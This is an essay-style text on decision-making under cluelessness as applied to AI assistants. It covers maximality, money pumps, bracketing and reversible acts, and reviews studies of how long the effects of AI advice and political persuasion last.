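Lewis's main argument that exact guesses are useful comes from forecasting. In December 2017 he gave a 10% probability that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019, though he knew little about the politics of most of the countries. None did, so he scored 0.02 on a scale where lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.5. He averaged about 0.23 over many questions, while the median forecaster scored about 0.32 on the same questions. Someone who used a set of probabilities instead of one, with any of them above one half, could not say that betting against a referendum at even odds was better than not betting.

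Forecasters can use records of how often similar events happened, but no one has such records for the distant future. Lewis replies that forecasters often have to go well beyond the records, for example when deciding how much a rumour about a White House chief of staff should change the odds that he will be dismissed. That is true, but such forecasts soon prove right or wrong, which is how we know they beat chance. The analogy therefore gives much more support to an exact guess about whether the student will be able to program next year than to one about whether the world will be better in two centuries if fewer people can program.

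### Choices that add up to a loss

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves a person certainly worse off, even though the person's principles allow each trade. Maximality appears to allow one. Suppose a developer has set the assistant to write code for students. The values of p run from 0.4 to 0.7, so switching to hints is permissible. A month later she considers switching back, which would cause a loss of 0.5 per student through confusion and rewritten instructions. Writing the code would now have an expected advantage of between +2.5 and −3.5, so switching back is also permissible. If she does, the assistant is writing code again, and on every function in her set she has done worse by 0.5 per student than if she had left it alone.

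The philosopher Adam Elga's version, which Mogensen discusses, uses two bets offered in quick succession. In *Summary*'s figures, the probability that some claim is true may lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, while bet B pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whether or not the claim is true. But A alone has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and B alone between −$7.50 and $10, so maximality allows a person to refuse each bet in turn and miss out on a guaranteed $5.

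One reply is to apply maximality to whole plans. Taking both bets is worth $5 on every function and refusing both is worth nothing, so refusing both is not a permissible plan. Refusing A and taking B is permissible, since it does better than taking both if the claim's probability is above 0.6. Similarly, the developer may keep the code, or switch to hints and stay there, but may not switch and switch back. This solves the problem, though it means that a person who has refused A must take B, while someone who was never offered A may refuse B, even though B offers them both the same prospects. That demand isn't absurd for a developer, because keeping to a plan is a large part of managing a product. But anyone who evaluates each of her decisions without its history will miss some of the mistakes.

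Other rules avoid Elga's problem but have their own. One ranks options by their lowest expected value in the set. A person who looks ahead under this rule takes both bets, but Mogensen objects that rationality surely doesn't require assuming the worst. If hints are worth exactly 0, the rule forbids writing the code, because the lowest expected value of writing it is −3, even though the highest is +3.

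Maximality can also allow an option that is never the best. Suppose the assistant can write half the code, with half the effects of writing all of it, but that splitting the work confuses students and lowers the value by 0.1. Writing half is then worth 1.4 at p = 0.4, better than hints, and −1.6 at p = 0.7, better than writing everything. Neither alternative beats it on every function, so maximality permits it. But tossing a coin to decide between full code and hints has an expected value 0.1 higher on every function. Elliott Thornley's essay, which won the competition that Aldred and Tremlett report, develops this point into a challenge to cluelessness. If people can identify options that some mixture always beats, they can rule them out, and if they can identify an option that is uniquely best on some function, they can choose it. Clifton calls the argument really neat but isn't much moved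 by it, because an option that is best on one function may be terrible on another. The coin also has a practical advantage here, because a developer who randomly gives some students code and others hints can compare the results.

### Deferring to a better judge

One might try to resolve complex cluelessness by asking what a better judge would think. In *Whose expected value?*, Clifton (2025) proposes a principle called Ideal Reflection, which says that a person should expect more good from one option than from another if and only if she expects that an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would do so. Clifton thinks that people who applied this principle consistently would become much less certain about the effects of their actions, because an ideal reasoner would consider vastly more hypotheses than they can. He thinks they would probably end up clueless. He also notes that it is hard to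 say what "ideal" means and that there may be no single ideal reasoner.

Deference alone doesn't lead to cluelessness. Suppose the evaluator thinks the judge is equally likely to put p at 0.4 or 0.6. Her own p should then be 0.5, and the assistant should write the code. She is clueless only if she can't assign probabilities to the judge's answers. Whether she should assign them is the same dispute about exact numbers, applied to the judge's opinion instead of the student's future.

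Chappell rejects deference with an argument from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose you can have one of two holidays, in the Alps or on a beach, and neither is better than the other, even with $20 added to one of them. The tickets are in two opaque bags, one in each, and the right-hand bag also contains $20. You should obviously take the right-hand bag, since each ticket is equally likely to be in either bag. But you know that if you looked inside, you would have no preference. Chappell concludes that it can be rational to choose the better prospect without expecting a better-informed judge to agree.

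One commenter replies that Hare's judge has extra information from looking into the bags, while Ideal Reflection concerns a judge who reasons better from the same evidence. Such a judge would also take the bag with the $20, so the example doesn't count against the principle. Molinari (2024) offers a more general reason to defer to people, that their beliefs would lead to better decisions than one's own. By that standard, an evaluator should defer to someone who has looked into the bags if that person can advise her, but she can't use the advice of an imaginary judge.

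Hare's example also fits the student's case less well. The two bags have identical prospects apart from the $20, as do two replies sent three seconds apart. Writing code and giving hints have different prospects, and the evaluator knows the reasons to expect that writing the code will leave the student less skilled. Chappell accepts that cases with known considerations on both sides are less straightforward and calls them judgment calls. For these, he suggests that acts with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good invisible ones. This is plausible for saving lives but weaker for finished homework, because the visible benefit and the suspected harm both come from the student not doing the work.

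### One disposition, many users

Greaves's conditions also hold for many everyday decisions, such as which job to accept or whether to have children. She notes in *Cluelessness* that most people make these choices somewhat arbitrarily and without much distress, and suggests that being paralysed by every such choice is closer to an illness. A tutor deciding whether to show one student the answer can reasonably choose in the same way. An AI developer's decisions are often more like Greaves's other examples, which are government policies such as raising taxes to pay for education.

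A developer who trains an assistant to write code on request chooses a disposition that will affect everyone who asks. If a million students ask, the total expected advantage of writing the code, on the earlier figures, is somewhere between +3 million and −3 million. Luck matters little with so many students, as with the television recommendations, so nearly all the uncertainty is about p, where the reasons conflict.

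Some effects arise only because so many people use the same assistant. If most students can get finished code, universities may replace take-home exercises with supervised exams, and employers may hire fewer beginners or hire them to check code instead of writing it. More people who never studied programming will make software, and fewer people may learn enough to notice its errors. The value of skill would also change, since an ability that everybody else is losing could become useless or very well paid. There are sensible reasons to expect both good and harm from these changes, and the reasons on each side aren't symmetrical.

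The same is true of advice and persuasion. A chatbot that slightly favours leaving unsatisfying jobs may help people find work that suits them, but may also make employers less willing to train staff who will soon leave. An assistant that gives every voter the same careful summary of the arguments about a railway may leave a town better informed, but with fewer people who have original arguments. A single human adviser with these habits would hardly affect employers or towns.

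A randomised trial can narrow the range for p. But all the students in it sit the same exams and apply to the same employers, so it can't show how universities and employers would respond if every student received finished code.

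## Whether effects that cannot be compared may be set aside

A developer who can't tell how universities and employers will respond to her assistant still has to decide how it answers students. If she wants the best outcome for everyone, it looks like a mistake to decide only by the effects she can compare, because the ones she leaves out may be much larger.

If she keeps them in, she may have no verdict. Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, argues for this in a 2026 essay with the same title as Greaves's paper, *Cluelessness*.

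### An argument against every impartial preference

The essay is about impartial preferences. Someone has an impartial preference for one act over another if they prefer it because its consequences are better for everyone, however far away or far in the future. The argument has three premises:

1. The normative premise is that an impartial preference for act A over act B needs a particular justification. One must expect that an idealised version of oneself, able to weigh up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
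2. The conceptual premise is that if people's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no grounds for expecting this idealised self to put A above B, below B or level with it.
3. The empirical premise is that people's understanding of the total consequences of any two acts is in fact that coarse.

If all three are true, nobody is justified in an impartial preference for any act over any other.

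The normative premise is less demanding than it sounds, because the expectation it requires can be a rough, informal weighing of reasons. The empirical premise relies mainly on unawareness, which means not having thought of some possible outcomes, or having only a coarse idea of them. A maintainer might imagine that most software still uses her date library in 2050. This outcome is coarse because it includes both worlds where the library is a dependable standard and worlds where a single flaw in it stops every hospital at once. She has also failed to imagine some outcomes at all.

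Suppose she considers every outcome she can think of and finds the patch better by 1 than leaving the library alone. She gives all the other outcomes together, known as the catch-all, a probability of 1%. Within the catch-all, she allows that the patch could be better or worse by up to 100. The patch's overall advantage then lies somewhere between

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 and 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99.

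A 1% probability for the catch-all is therefore enough to leave open whether the expected value is positive or negative, if the unimagined outcomes could matter a hundred times as much as the imagined ones. Nobody knows whether 1% is the right figure, and *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) cites philosophers of science who see no principled way to decide how probable the catch-all is.

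The argument doesn't rule out other grounds for choice. DiGiovanni notes that rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide people who are clueless about total consequences. A chatbot that falsely tells a shopper a television has 8K resolution is still lying to her. The shopper can also judge the recommendation by whether it served her own purposes, since that doesn't require an impartial judgment about its effects on everyone.

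### Objections to the three premises

The right response depends on which premise is false. According to DiGiovanni, someone who rejects the normative premise, and thinks they may justify an act by the consequences they can assess, should probably favour near-term causes. Someone who rejects the conceptual premise and trusts their best guess should look for acts that still seem best once they have counted even far-fetched considerations.

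The essay competition that Thornley won, run by the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026, asked for criticisms of this argument. According to the launch notice, *Announcing*, an entry that meaningfully changed how people think about cluelessness could win up to $50,000. Aldred and Tremlett report that the competition received 76 essays and that the judges did not award this prize because no entry had significantly changed their minds. The judges, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Mogensen, have all published arguments for cluelessness, so their decision is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

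*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* argues against the normative premise. In its example, somebody considers giving £1,000 to a malaria charity. Losing the money is a modest reason against giving, and the good evidence that nets prevent deaths is a strong reason in favour. The effects on population, and on the animals that the surviving children will eat, are uncertain. The essay argues that people should begin with such reasons and reach a judgment about total welfare only if they can weigh them. If they began with total welfare, they would have to work out all the effects of the gift and then put every human and animal experience on one scale. The essay also asks whether the idealised self has only our evidence or knows every consequence. Even a being that knew everything about human happiness and the pain of fish might find no common scale for them.

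The question about the idealised self is fair, although it is partly answered by Clifton's principle of Ideal Reflection, in which the ideal reasoner has the same evidence as the person choosing. The rest of the essay doesn't refute the argument, because it accepts that the donor may remain clueless about the overall answer. DiGiovanni can agree that there are reasons on each side and still deny that they add up to an impartial preference.

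Greaves and MacAskill object to the conceptual premise, arguing that unawareness is no more of a problem for expected value than ordinary uncertainty, because in both cases people lack information about the outcomes and can still make trade-offs between them. DiGiovanni replies that under unawareness people can't say exactly which outcomes they are trading off, as they can under ordinary uncertainty. Richard Ngo similarly objects that people are unaware of many possibilities when they make everyday decisions, yet aren't clueless about those decisions. The reply is that a person's understanding is too coarse only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details.

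These objections hold for many decisions. Maintainers already allow for bugs that nobody has thought of, and can do so sensibly because records of earlier releases show how often such bugs appear and how much harm they do. No such records exist for the distant future, so the reply is stronger there.

Lewis's defence of forecasting suggests another objection, that people's hunches about which act is better are worth following if they are right even slightly more often than chance. DiGiovanni answers that there is no direct evidence that hunches about total consequences are better than chance. People may mostly think of possibilities that happen to interest them, and attempts to do good on a large scale have often run into new considerations that reversed the verdict. This answer seems right, because no one can observe anything about the distant future that would show whether a hunch is right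 51% of the time, and so worth following, or 49% of the time, and so worth reversing.

MacAskill and Nate Soares, an AI risk researcher, suggest in different ways that the unknown consequences cancel in expectation, because nobody knows which direction they point in. That would defeat the empirical premise. DiGiovanni replies that discovering a new possible consequence should change our beliefs about those still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry. One reader, Robi Rahman, objected that such a discovery is information about the direction of the error, so people should update on it and act. DiGiovanni answered that the information suggests several directions at once, and that having conflicting evidence is different from having none. This is the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness, and cancellation works only for the simple kind.

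Another entry, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, questions how far the empirical premise extends. It is a short story about a train whose stations are choices, each more realistic than the last. Passengers have to get off before the train reaches a country where people's impartial preferences are no better justified than the opposite ones. The first station is a decision not to press a button that is certain to kill everyone. At later stations passengers stop a superintelligent AI, then a group of bioengineers, from trying to exterminate humanity, and finally try to persuade the US government to take the dangers of nuclear weapons more seriously.

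The choices become harder partly because of what the story calls the Smokey Bear effect, after the American mascot for preventing forest fires. Just as putting out every small fire can make a later one worse, preventing a small catastrophe may leave humanity less prepared for a larger one. The effect hardly matters for the AI, which would probably kill everyone, but it matters more for a nuclear war that some people would survive. An experienced passenger called Tony thinks the border comes well before the first realistic choice, but can't say exactly where it is.

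One commenter objects that the first station is easy only because the description of the button includes its long-run consequences, and that a button whose label might be false would be much harder to judge. Asked elsewhere whether people must always be clueless, DiGiovanni said it was plausible that much better evidence and models would allow some comparisons. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone has such evidence now, and a single realistic counterexample would refute the claim that we are clueless about every pair of acts. A request for help making a deadly pathogen could be one, since it resembles the bioengineers' station and a chatbot could really receive it. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse such requests without settling this, because the rule against helping someone commit murder doesn't depend on comparing total consequences.

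### Deciding by the effects one can compare

Even if the argument succeeds for most outputs, an evaluator could keep the impartial aim and apply it only to the consequences she can assess. *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, another competition entry, defends this approach by arguing that only knowable consequences can give people reasons to choose. It draws an analogy with induction, the inference from past cases to future ones. Nobody can prove that the world is regular enough for induction to work, but people can learn about the world only if it is, so it is rational for them to assume so. Similarly, the essay argues, people who want to do good can act only on the consequences they can know about, so they should do that and try to extend their knowledge.

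One reader replied that doing good within part of the world, while knowing that the effect on the whole is indeterminate, is a different aim from doing good on balance and needs its own justification. The reader is right that the aims differ. A developer who chooses the assistant's behaviour by its effects on students, and leaves out the effects on employers, can claim to have done well by the students but not to have made the world better.

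Kollin and colleagues turn the approach into exact rules, which they call bracketing. They divide an act's consequences among beneficiaries, which may be people, shorter episodes of people's lives, or regions of space and time. As in the previous section, a set of probability functions represents the evaluator's beliefs. One act is better than another for a group of beneficiaries if its expected value for the group is at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. If its expected value is higher on some functions and lower on others, the comparison for that group is indeterminate.

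Suppose a chatbot is deciding whether to advise a user to leave her job, and only three people are affected. The user is certain to be better off by 5. Her sister, who will lend her money, is certain to be worse off by 2. The man who takes over her old post will be better off by 20 if the firm prospers and worse off by 20 if it fails. If p is the probability that the firm prospers, his expected gain is 40p − 20. The evidence about the firm is so mixed that p could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, so his expected gain is between −8 and +8. The total expected gain for all three is therefore between −5 and +11, and maximality permits either reply.

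**Bottom-up bracketing** considers each beneficiary separately. It leaves out anyone for whom the comparison is indeterminate and adds up the effects on the rest. Here it leaves out the successor and adds the user's 5 to the sister's −2, which gives +3, so the chatbot should advise the user to leave.

**Top-down bracketing** looks for groups of beneficiaries for whom the acts can be determinately compared, but could not be if anyone else were added. It favors an act that is at least as good for every such group and better for at least one. The user and her sister form such a group, because adding the successor makes the comparison indeterminate. They are the only such group, so top-down bracketing also supports the advice to leave.

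Both rules count the sister's loss. If she stood to lose 6, the two women's total would be −1, and both rules would oppose the advice. But the rules differ on when to leave people out. If the successor's expected gain were only between −2 and +2, the total for all three would be between +1 and +5. Top-down bracketing would then leave nobody out, but bottom-up bracketing would still leave out the successor.

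### When one option is better whatever happens

Bottom-up bracketing considers people one at a time, so it can miss something that is certain about them as a group. In an example from Kollin and colleagues, with names added here, a coding agent can write patch A or patch B. The effects depend on which of two operating systems becomes the standard, and nobody has any idea how probable each outcome is.

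| | Maintainer | Company X | Company Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patch A**, first system wins | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| **Patch A**, second system wins | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| **Patch B**, first system wins | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| **Patch B**, second system wins | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Patch B is better by 9 whichever system wins. But company X does better with A if the first system wins and with B if the second does, and the reverse is true of company Y. Bottom-up bracketing therefore excludes both companies, counts only the maintainer's gain of 1, and recommends patch A. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that one should prefer an option that is better in every state of the world. Top-down bracketing recommends B, because the comparison is determinate for all three beneficiaries together. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down rule for this reason.

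*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026), defends the other rule and shared second place in the competition. Its central idea is that altruistic reasons come from individual people. The maintainer has a definite complaint against patch B, and neither company has one against patch A, so it's unclear why the total should override the maintainer's complaint. One judge, whose comments Aldred and Tremlett publish, moved towards the bottom-up rule after reading the essay.

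Another judge doubted that the rule gives this verdict. Suppose someone gives the name Twiggy to whichever company would gain 20 from patch B. Patch A is then certain to leave Twiggy 20 worse off, the other company 10 better off and the maintainer 1 better off. Every comparison is now determinate, and the bottom-up rule recommends B. Only the descriptions of the companies have changed, so the defence needs an account of which descriptions pick out an individual. Such an account is plausible for people alive today, but much harder to give for people not yet born.

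Top-down bracketing has a similar oddity. Suppose a second maintainer also gains 1 from patch A. A team that considers only the first maintainer and company X will choose A, because the maintainer's gain is the only determinate effect. A team that considers only the second maintainer and company Y will choose A for the same reason. But a team that considers all four will choose B, which is better by 8 in total. Kollin and colleagues accept this because the two companies together provide a strong reason for B that neither provides alone. So an evaluator can't divide the affected people among teams and combine their verdicts.

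### Rankings that go in circles

Both forms of bracketing can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin and colleagues give an example with two beneficiaries. These could be a user who asks a chatbot for business advice and the user's partner. The partner's result depends on whether demand rises or falls, and again nobody has any idea how likely each is.

| | User | Partner if demand rises | Partner if demand falls |
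|---|---|---|---|
| **Reply A** | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| **Reply B** | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| **Reply C** | 0 | 10 | 20 |

A is better than B, because the comparison for the partner is indeterminate and the user does better with A. B is better than C for the same reason. But C is better than A, because the partner does better with C by at least 8 whatever happens to demand, which outweighs the user's loss of 2.

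Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually turns raters' comparisons into one score for each reply, and no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. If a developer trained a model on such comparisons in this way, the scores would misrepresent at least one of the three verdicts, and which one might depend on how often each pair appeared in the data.

Kollin and colleagues respond first to the case in which all three replies are available at once. They adopt a rule under which an option is impermissible only if some other option beats it and everything it beats. Replies A, B and C are then all permissible, but a slightly worse copy of A is not, because A beats the copy and everything the copy beats.

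A series of trades is a harder case. Suppose someone has A and can first swap it for the slightly worse copy, and if they refuse, can swap it for B and then for C. If they plan ahead by the circular ranking, they will accept the worse copy, because they expect to end up with B otherwise and rank the copy above B. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by considering whole plans. They discard every plan containing a step that is worse, on the whole set of probability functions, than an available alternative, and then apply bracketing to the remaining plans. Under this method, the person refuses the copy and swaps A for B.

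The repair works, but its proponents admit a drawback. The person ends up with B even though bracketing ranks the worse copy above B when the two are compared alone. They also suspect that their rule sometimes fails to recommend gathering information when doing so seems obviously worthwhile. That would be a serious defect in a rule for judging AI outputs. A follow-up study of users is valuable because it may make an indeterminate comparison determinate, and a rule that leaves out indeterminate effects may also leave out the benefit of studying them.

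### Which effects belong together

The verdict that bracketing gives depends on how one divides up the effects. A reader of *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* showed this with the paper's own example of a malaria donation. If the donor puts the children who survive malaria in one group and everything else in another, the overall value of the second group is indeterminate, so the donor sets it aside and the donation counts as good. But the donor could instead put the animals that those children will eat in one group and everything else, including the children, in another. The value of the second group is again indeterminate, but now the donation counts as bad. DiGiovanni likewise objects that the choice of which effects to group together as ones we can weigh up seems arbitrary.

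Top-down bracketing avoids some of this arbitrariness by considering every possible grouping, but it then often gives no verdict. A reader of *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument* described a campaign to reduce meat-eating that is good for farmed animals, bad for wild animals and indeterminate for the two together. One of the largest determinate groups favours the campaign and another opposes it, so top-down bracketing recommends neither choice.

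The choice of units is also difficult. If the units are people, identity-affecting acts are a problem, because some people exist only if the act is performed. If not existing counts as zero, each person who will live happily only if the chatbot gives its advice has a definite stake in it, so these people can't be set aside as indeterminate. Other people will live happily only if the chatbot doesn't give the advice, and no one can say which group is larger or happier. One of the competition's judges expects the same problem with malaria nets, which seem good for some people in the distant future and bad for others.

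Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time instead, which exist whatever anyone does. An evaluator could then count effects on the user's street over the next year and set aside effects in the thirtieth century. This is more practical but harder to justify, because the appeal of bracketing is that one shouldn't sacrifice an identifiable person's interests to a guess, and a region has no interests.

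Metanormative bracketing avoids dividing up consequences by applying the idea to moral views. Suppose a developer gives 90% weight to a consequentialist view that counts all effects equally, and 10% weight to a view on which honesty matters for its own sake. She is considering whether a chatbot may lie to sell a television. On the honesty view, telling the truth is better by 5. On the consequentialist view, it is better by anything from −100 to +100. The weighted average runs from −89.5 to +90.5, so it doesn't determine whether lying or telling the truth is better. Metanormative bracketing uses the largest sets of views that give a determinate answer when taken together. The only such set here contains just the honesty view, so the chatbot should tell the truth.

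This explains how someone who takes cluelessness seriously can still condemn an obvious wrong. It's less useful for harder choices, because there is no agreed way to count moral views. Splitting the honesty view in two, or merging it with a view about loyalty, can sometimes change the result.

### Heuristics and acts one can undo

David Thorstad and Mogensen proposed in 2020 that people can compare acts using heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the information, instead of estimating expected value. They also criticised the use of imprecise credences to represent cluelessness, partly because the resulting choice rules permit too much. Kollin and colleagues reply that this objection judges a description of people's beliefs by whether it leads to convenient choices. This is a fair point about beliefs, but someone who has to choose can still reasonably object to a rule that permits almost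 everything.

DiGiovanni objects that when a heuristic favours an act, that doesn't explain why the act's total consequences should be better. To justify an impartial preference, one would need a reason to believe that the heuristic tracks total consequences. The first section raised the same difficulty about calling a rule of thumb reliable. If a rule tells chatbots to ask what a shopper needs, someone can check whether shoppers who were asked were happier with their purchases, but no one can check the rule's effects over the next thousand years. Following heuristics is therefore sensible when one is clueless about total consequences, but it doesn't reduce that cluelessness.

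Doing nothing has distant consequences, as a chatbot's refusal does, although many people's first heuristic would be to do nothing when the effects are unclear. *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument* points out that someone who can justify the claim that doing nothing is safer isn't completely clueless about the case.

A more promising heuristic is to prefer reversible acts. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that irreversible consequences are one reason why some computer-based tasks are hard to automate, such as a judge publishing a sentence or a doctor starting chemotherapy. Li draws on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain, there is value in being able to act differently as information arrives.

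Suppose the coding agent can add its new date reader to the library with or without a switch that restores the old one. If the new reader works well, users gain 10. If it works badly, they lose 10 without the switch but only 2 with it, because they can go back to the old reader. Building and maintaining the switch subtracts 1 either way. With the switch, the expected gain is 10p − 2(1 − p) − 1, where p is the probability that the new reader works well. The maintainer's probabilities range from 0.4 to 0.7.

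| Probability that the new reader works well | Expected gain without the switch | Expected gain with the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 5.4 |

Without the switch, the maintainer can't say whether the new reader is better than the old one, but with it the new reader is better on every probability function in her set, so maximality favours it. The new reader with the switch is also better than the new reader without it. The calculation in the table includes the later decision to go back, so it counts flexibility correctly and needs no extra rule. Li's claim that maximising expected value systematically undervalues flexibility is true of calculations that stop at the first decision, but not of this one.

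Similarly, the chatbot could suggest that the user ask for three months of unpaid leave before she resigns, and an assistant discussing the railway could mention that the town might test demand with a bus service first. These are good suggestions when the relevant facts will emerge in time. But the switch doesn't help with a harm that nobody notices until all the other software depends on the new reader. DiGiovanni also doesn't think that leaving decisions to a better-informed future solves cluelessness about total consequences. Li also mentions the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought people should give extra weight to catastrophic outcomes when consequences are irreversible. This helps when only one option risks a catastrophe, but a clueless person can imagine either option leading to one.

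### Late effects and incomparable effects

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term projects, because people are generally more clueless about later effects. They add that even attempts to secure good long-lasting outcomes may backfire. For example, cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research on new pathogens could help someone build a weapon. Greaves and MacAskill are more confident about some long-run projects. They doubt that any reasonable probability function implies that work on reducing AI risk saves as little as 0.001 lives per $100.

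This dispute is about how much people know, and the dates of the effects don't settle it. Kollin and colleagues reject discounting later effects as a substitute for bracketing, partly because people can be more clueless about some early effects than about some later ones. The table compares bracketing with a rule that counts every effect in the next five years and none afterwards.

| Effect of the output | When it happens | Five-year rule | Bracketing |
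|---|---|---|---|
| **Job:** the user's successor likes the post or hates it | This month | Counts it | Leaves it out |
| **Job:** the user loses a pension she was about to qualify for | In thirty years | Leaves it out | Counts it |
| **Patch:** programmers who wrote the old reader move to other work, for better or worse | This month | Counts it | Leaves it out |
| **Patch:** the new reader fails on a date that anyone can calculate | 2038 | Leaves it out | Counts it |
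| **Voter:** she and her brother argue about the tax and become closer or quarrel | This week | Counts it | Leaves it out |
| **Voter:** the town makes fixed repayments on its railway loan | Over thirty years | Leaves out most of it | Counts it |

In the job case, an evaluator who used the five-year rule would miss the most important fact about the advice. If the user would qualify for the pension by staying another five months, a good adviser would tell her to wait, even though the loss is decades away. The evaluator would also have to estimate how the successor will feel about the post, which nobody can do from a chat with the user.

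The failure date in the patch case could be real. Many programs have stored time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, in a format that reaches its limit on 19 January 2038. If the agent made the library faster by using that format, a reviewer can mark the patch down today. The harm is more than eleven years away, but it is more predictable than most of what will happen to the library next month.

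However, bracketing sets aside whole beneficiaries rather than single effects, so it can exclude even a predictable harm. Suppose that each programmer who has to repair software in 2038 is certain to lose 5, and that the patch's expected effect on the rest of their life could be anything from −50 to +50. If the units are whole lives, the total for each programmer ranges from −55 to +45. The comparison is therefore indeterminate, and the bottom-up rule leaves out the programmer, including the certain loss. If the units are single days, the day of the repair counts, provided that the unknown effects on that day are smaller than the loss. An evaluator who wants predictable harms to count therefore has to choose small units, but the theory doesn't require her to.

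The voter case shows that bracketing can fail even when the sign of every effect is known. Suppose that taxpayers will lose 100 in total and passengers will gain between 50 and 200, so that the overall effect lies between −50 and +100. Neither group can be left out as indeterminate, because the railway is certainly bad for taxpayers as a group and certainly good for passengers. Since these effects have opposite signs, neither form of bracketing gives a verdict. Bracketing therefore does not support an assistant's trying to persuade the voter for or against the railway. The assistant can still tell her what the railway would cost and who would use it, and the rule against dishonesty forbids it to exaggerate either.

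## How long the effects of AI advice, code and persuasion have been followed

An evaluator who relies on the effects she can compare can use only those that someone has measured, and much of the research stops early. *Talk2AI* (2026), which presents a dataset of people's conversations with AI systems over several sessions, notes that studies of AI persuasion often record only the change in opinion immediately after a single conversation. But some researchers have followed up with people weeks or months later, and others have tracked accepted AI code to see how soon someone changes it.

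### Advice and well-being

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, followed people for two to three weeks after a conversation with GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. It recruited 2,302 people to represent the UK population. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with the model, while a control group discussed hobbies or interests. Participants answered questionnaires about mood and well-being before and straight after the conversation, and about 95% answered them again at the follow-up.

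At the follow-up, 76% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot had also given the control group suggestions about hobbies, and 60% of them said they had followed those. Straight after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem had lower well-being than the control group, by 0.09 on a scale that combined the questionnaires. Two to three weeks later the gap was 0.02, and the data were compatible with anything from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better, so the early harm had either disappeared or become too small to detect.

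In every group, about 6% to 8% of people got markedly worse on short tests of depression and anxiety. Without the control group, an evaluator might have blamed the chatbot for this. She might also have credited the advice with helping, because people who followed it felt better at the follow-up than people who ignored it. But the same was true of people who followed suggestions about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

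The trial is a poor guide to what happens outside it because the researchers relied on people's own reports of what they had done, and their software replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without this filter, 22 participants would have received at least one such reply. The follow-up of two to three weeks is also too short to judge the advice in the job example, since a user who resigned may still be working out her notice. About 65% of those who discussed careers said they had followed the advice, and across all topics participants reported following high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time.

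An average well-being score can also miss effects on particular parts of someone's life. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites experiments in which sycophantic advice, which flatters or simply agrees with the user, changed how people felt about their relationships with others. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, giving the chatbot personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 74% to 78%. It also raised well-being at the follow-up by 0.05, though only to the level of people who had talked about hobbies.

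Studies of regular chatbot use last longer, but their comparisons are often weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomised trial that varied how people interacted with a chatbot and what they talked about. By the end, people in all conditions were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial can compare kinds of chatbot use but can't show whether chatbots caused these overall changes. The paper mentions holidays and the time of year as possible causes.

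*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial, among US college students, of an app with a well-being chatbot called Sunnie. The researchers wanted to know whether the app raises well-being, prevents a decline, or both. This is a good question for any long study, because an app that prevents a decline looks useless if researchers compare its users only with their own earlier scores.

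*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier study that followed new users of the companion app Replika for 12 weeks, with regular surveys and interviews. That is at least four times as long as the advice trial's follow-up. But these users had already chosen Replika, and nobody knows how they would have felt without it. The paper also cites a finding that people who talked to chatbots for longer were lonelier and more dependent on them, though this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

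### How much of an opinion change remains

Randomised experiments have followed the effects of AI persuasion for longer than those of AI advice or code. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with AI models that tried to change their opinion on a political issue (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). A month after the first of their three experiments, they asked participants for their opinions again and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

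In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the persuaders were either AI models or people, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The control group discussed a non-political topic. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversation.

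Of the 4,055 people in the original analysis, 2,782 answered the follow-up and 31% did not. Among the conversations followed up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, and the AI's advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for drop-out in several ways. They had not preregistered the follow-up, but they analysed it with the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments.

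The two studies suggest that most of the opinion change disappears quickly while a small part stays, though the comparison is rough because they used different models and issues. If about 39% of the effect survived each month, an effect of 12.9 points would fall to about 0.001 points after ten months, but the measured effect was still 1.9 points. An evaluator who assumed that the first month's rate of loss would continue would wrongly conclude that nothing was left.

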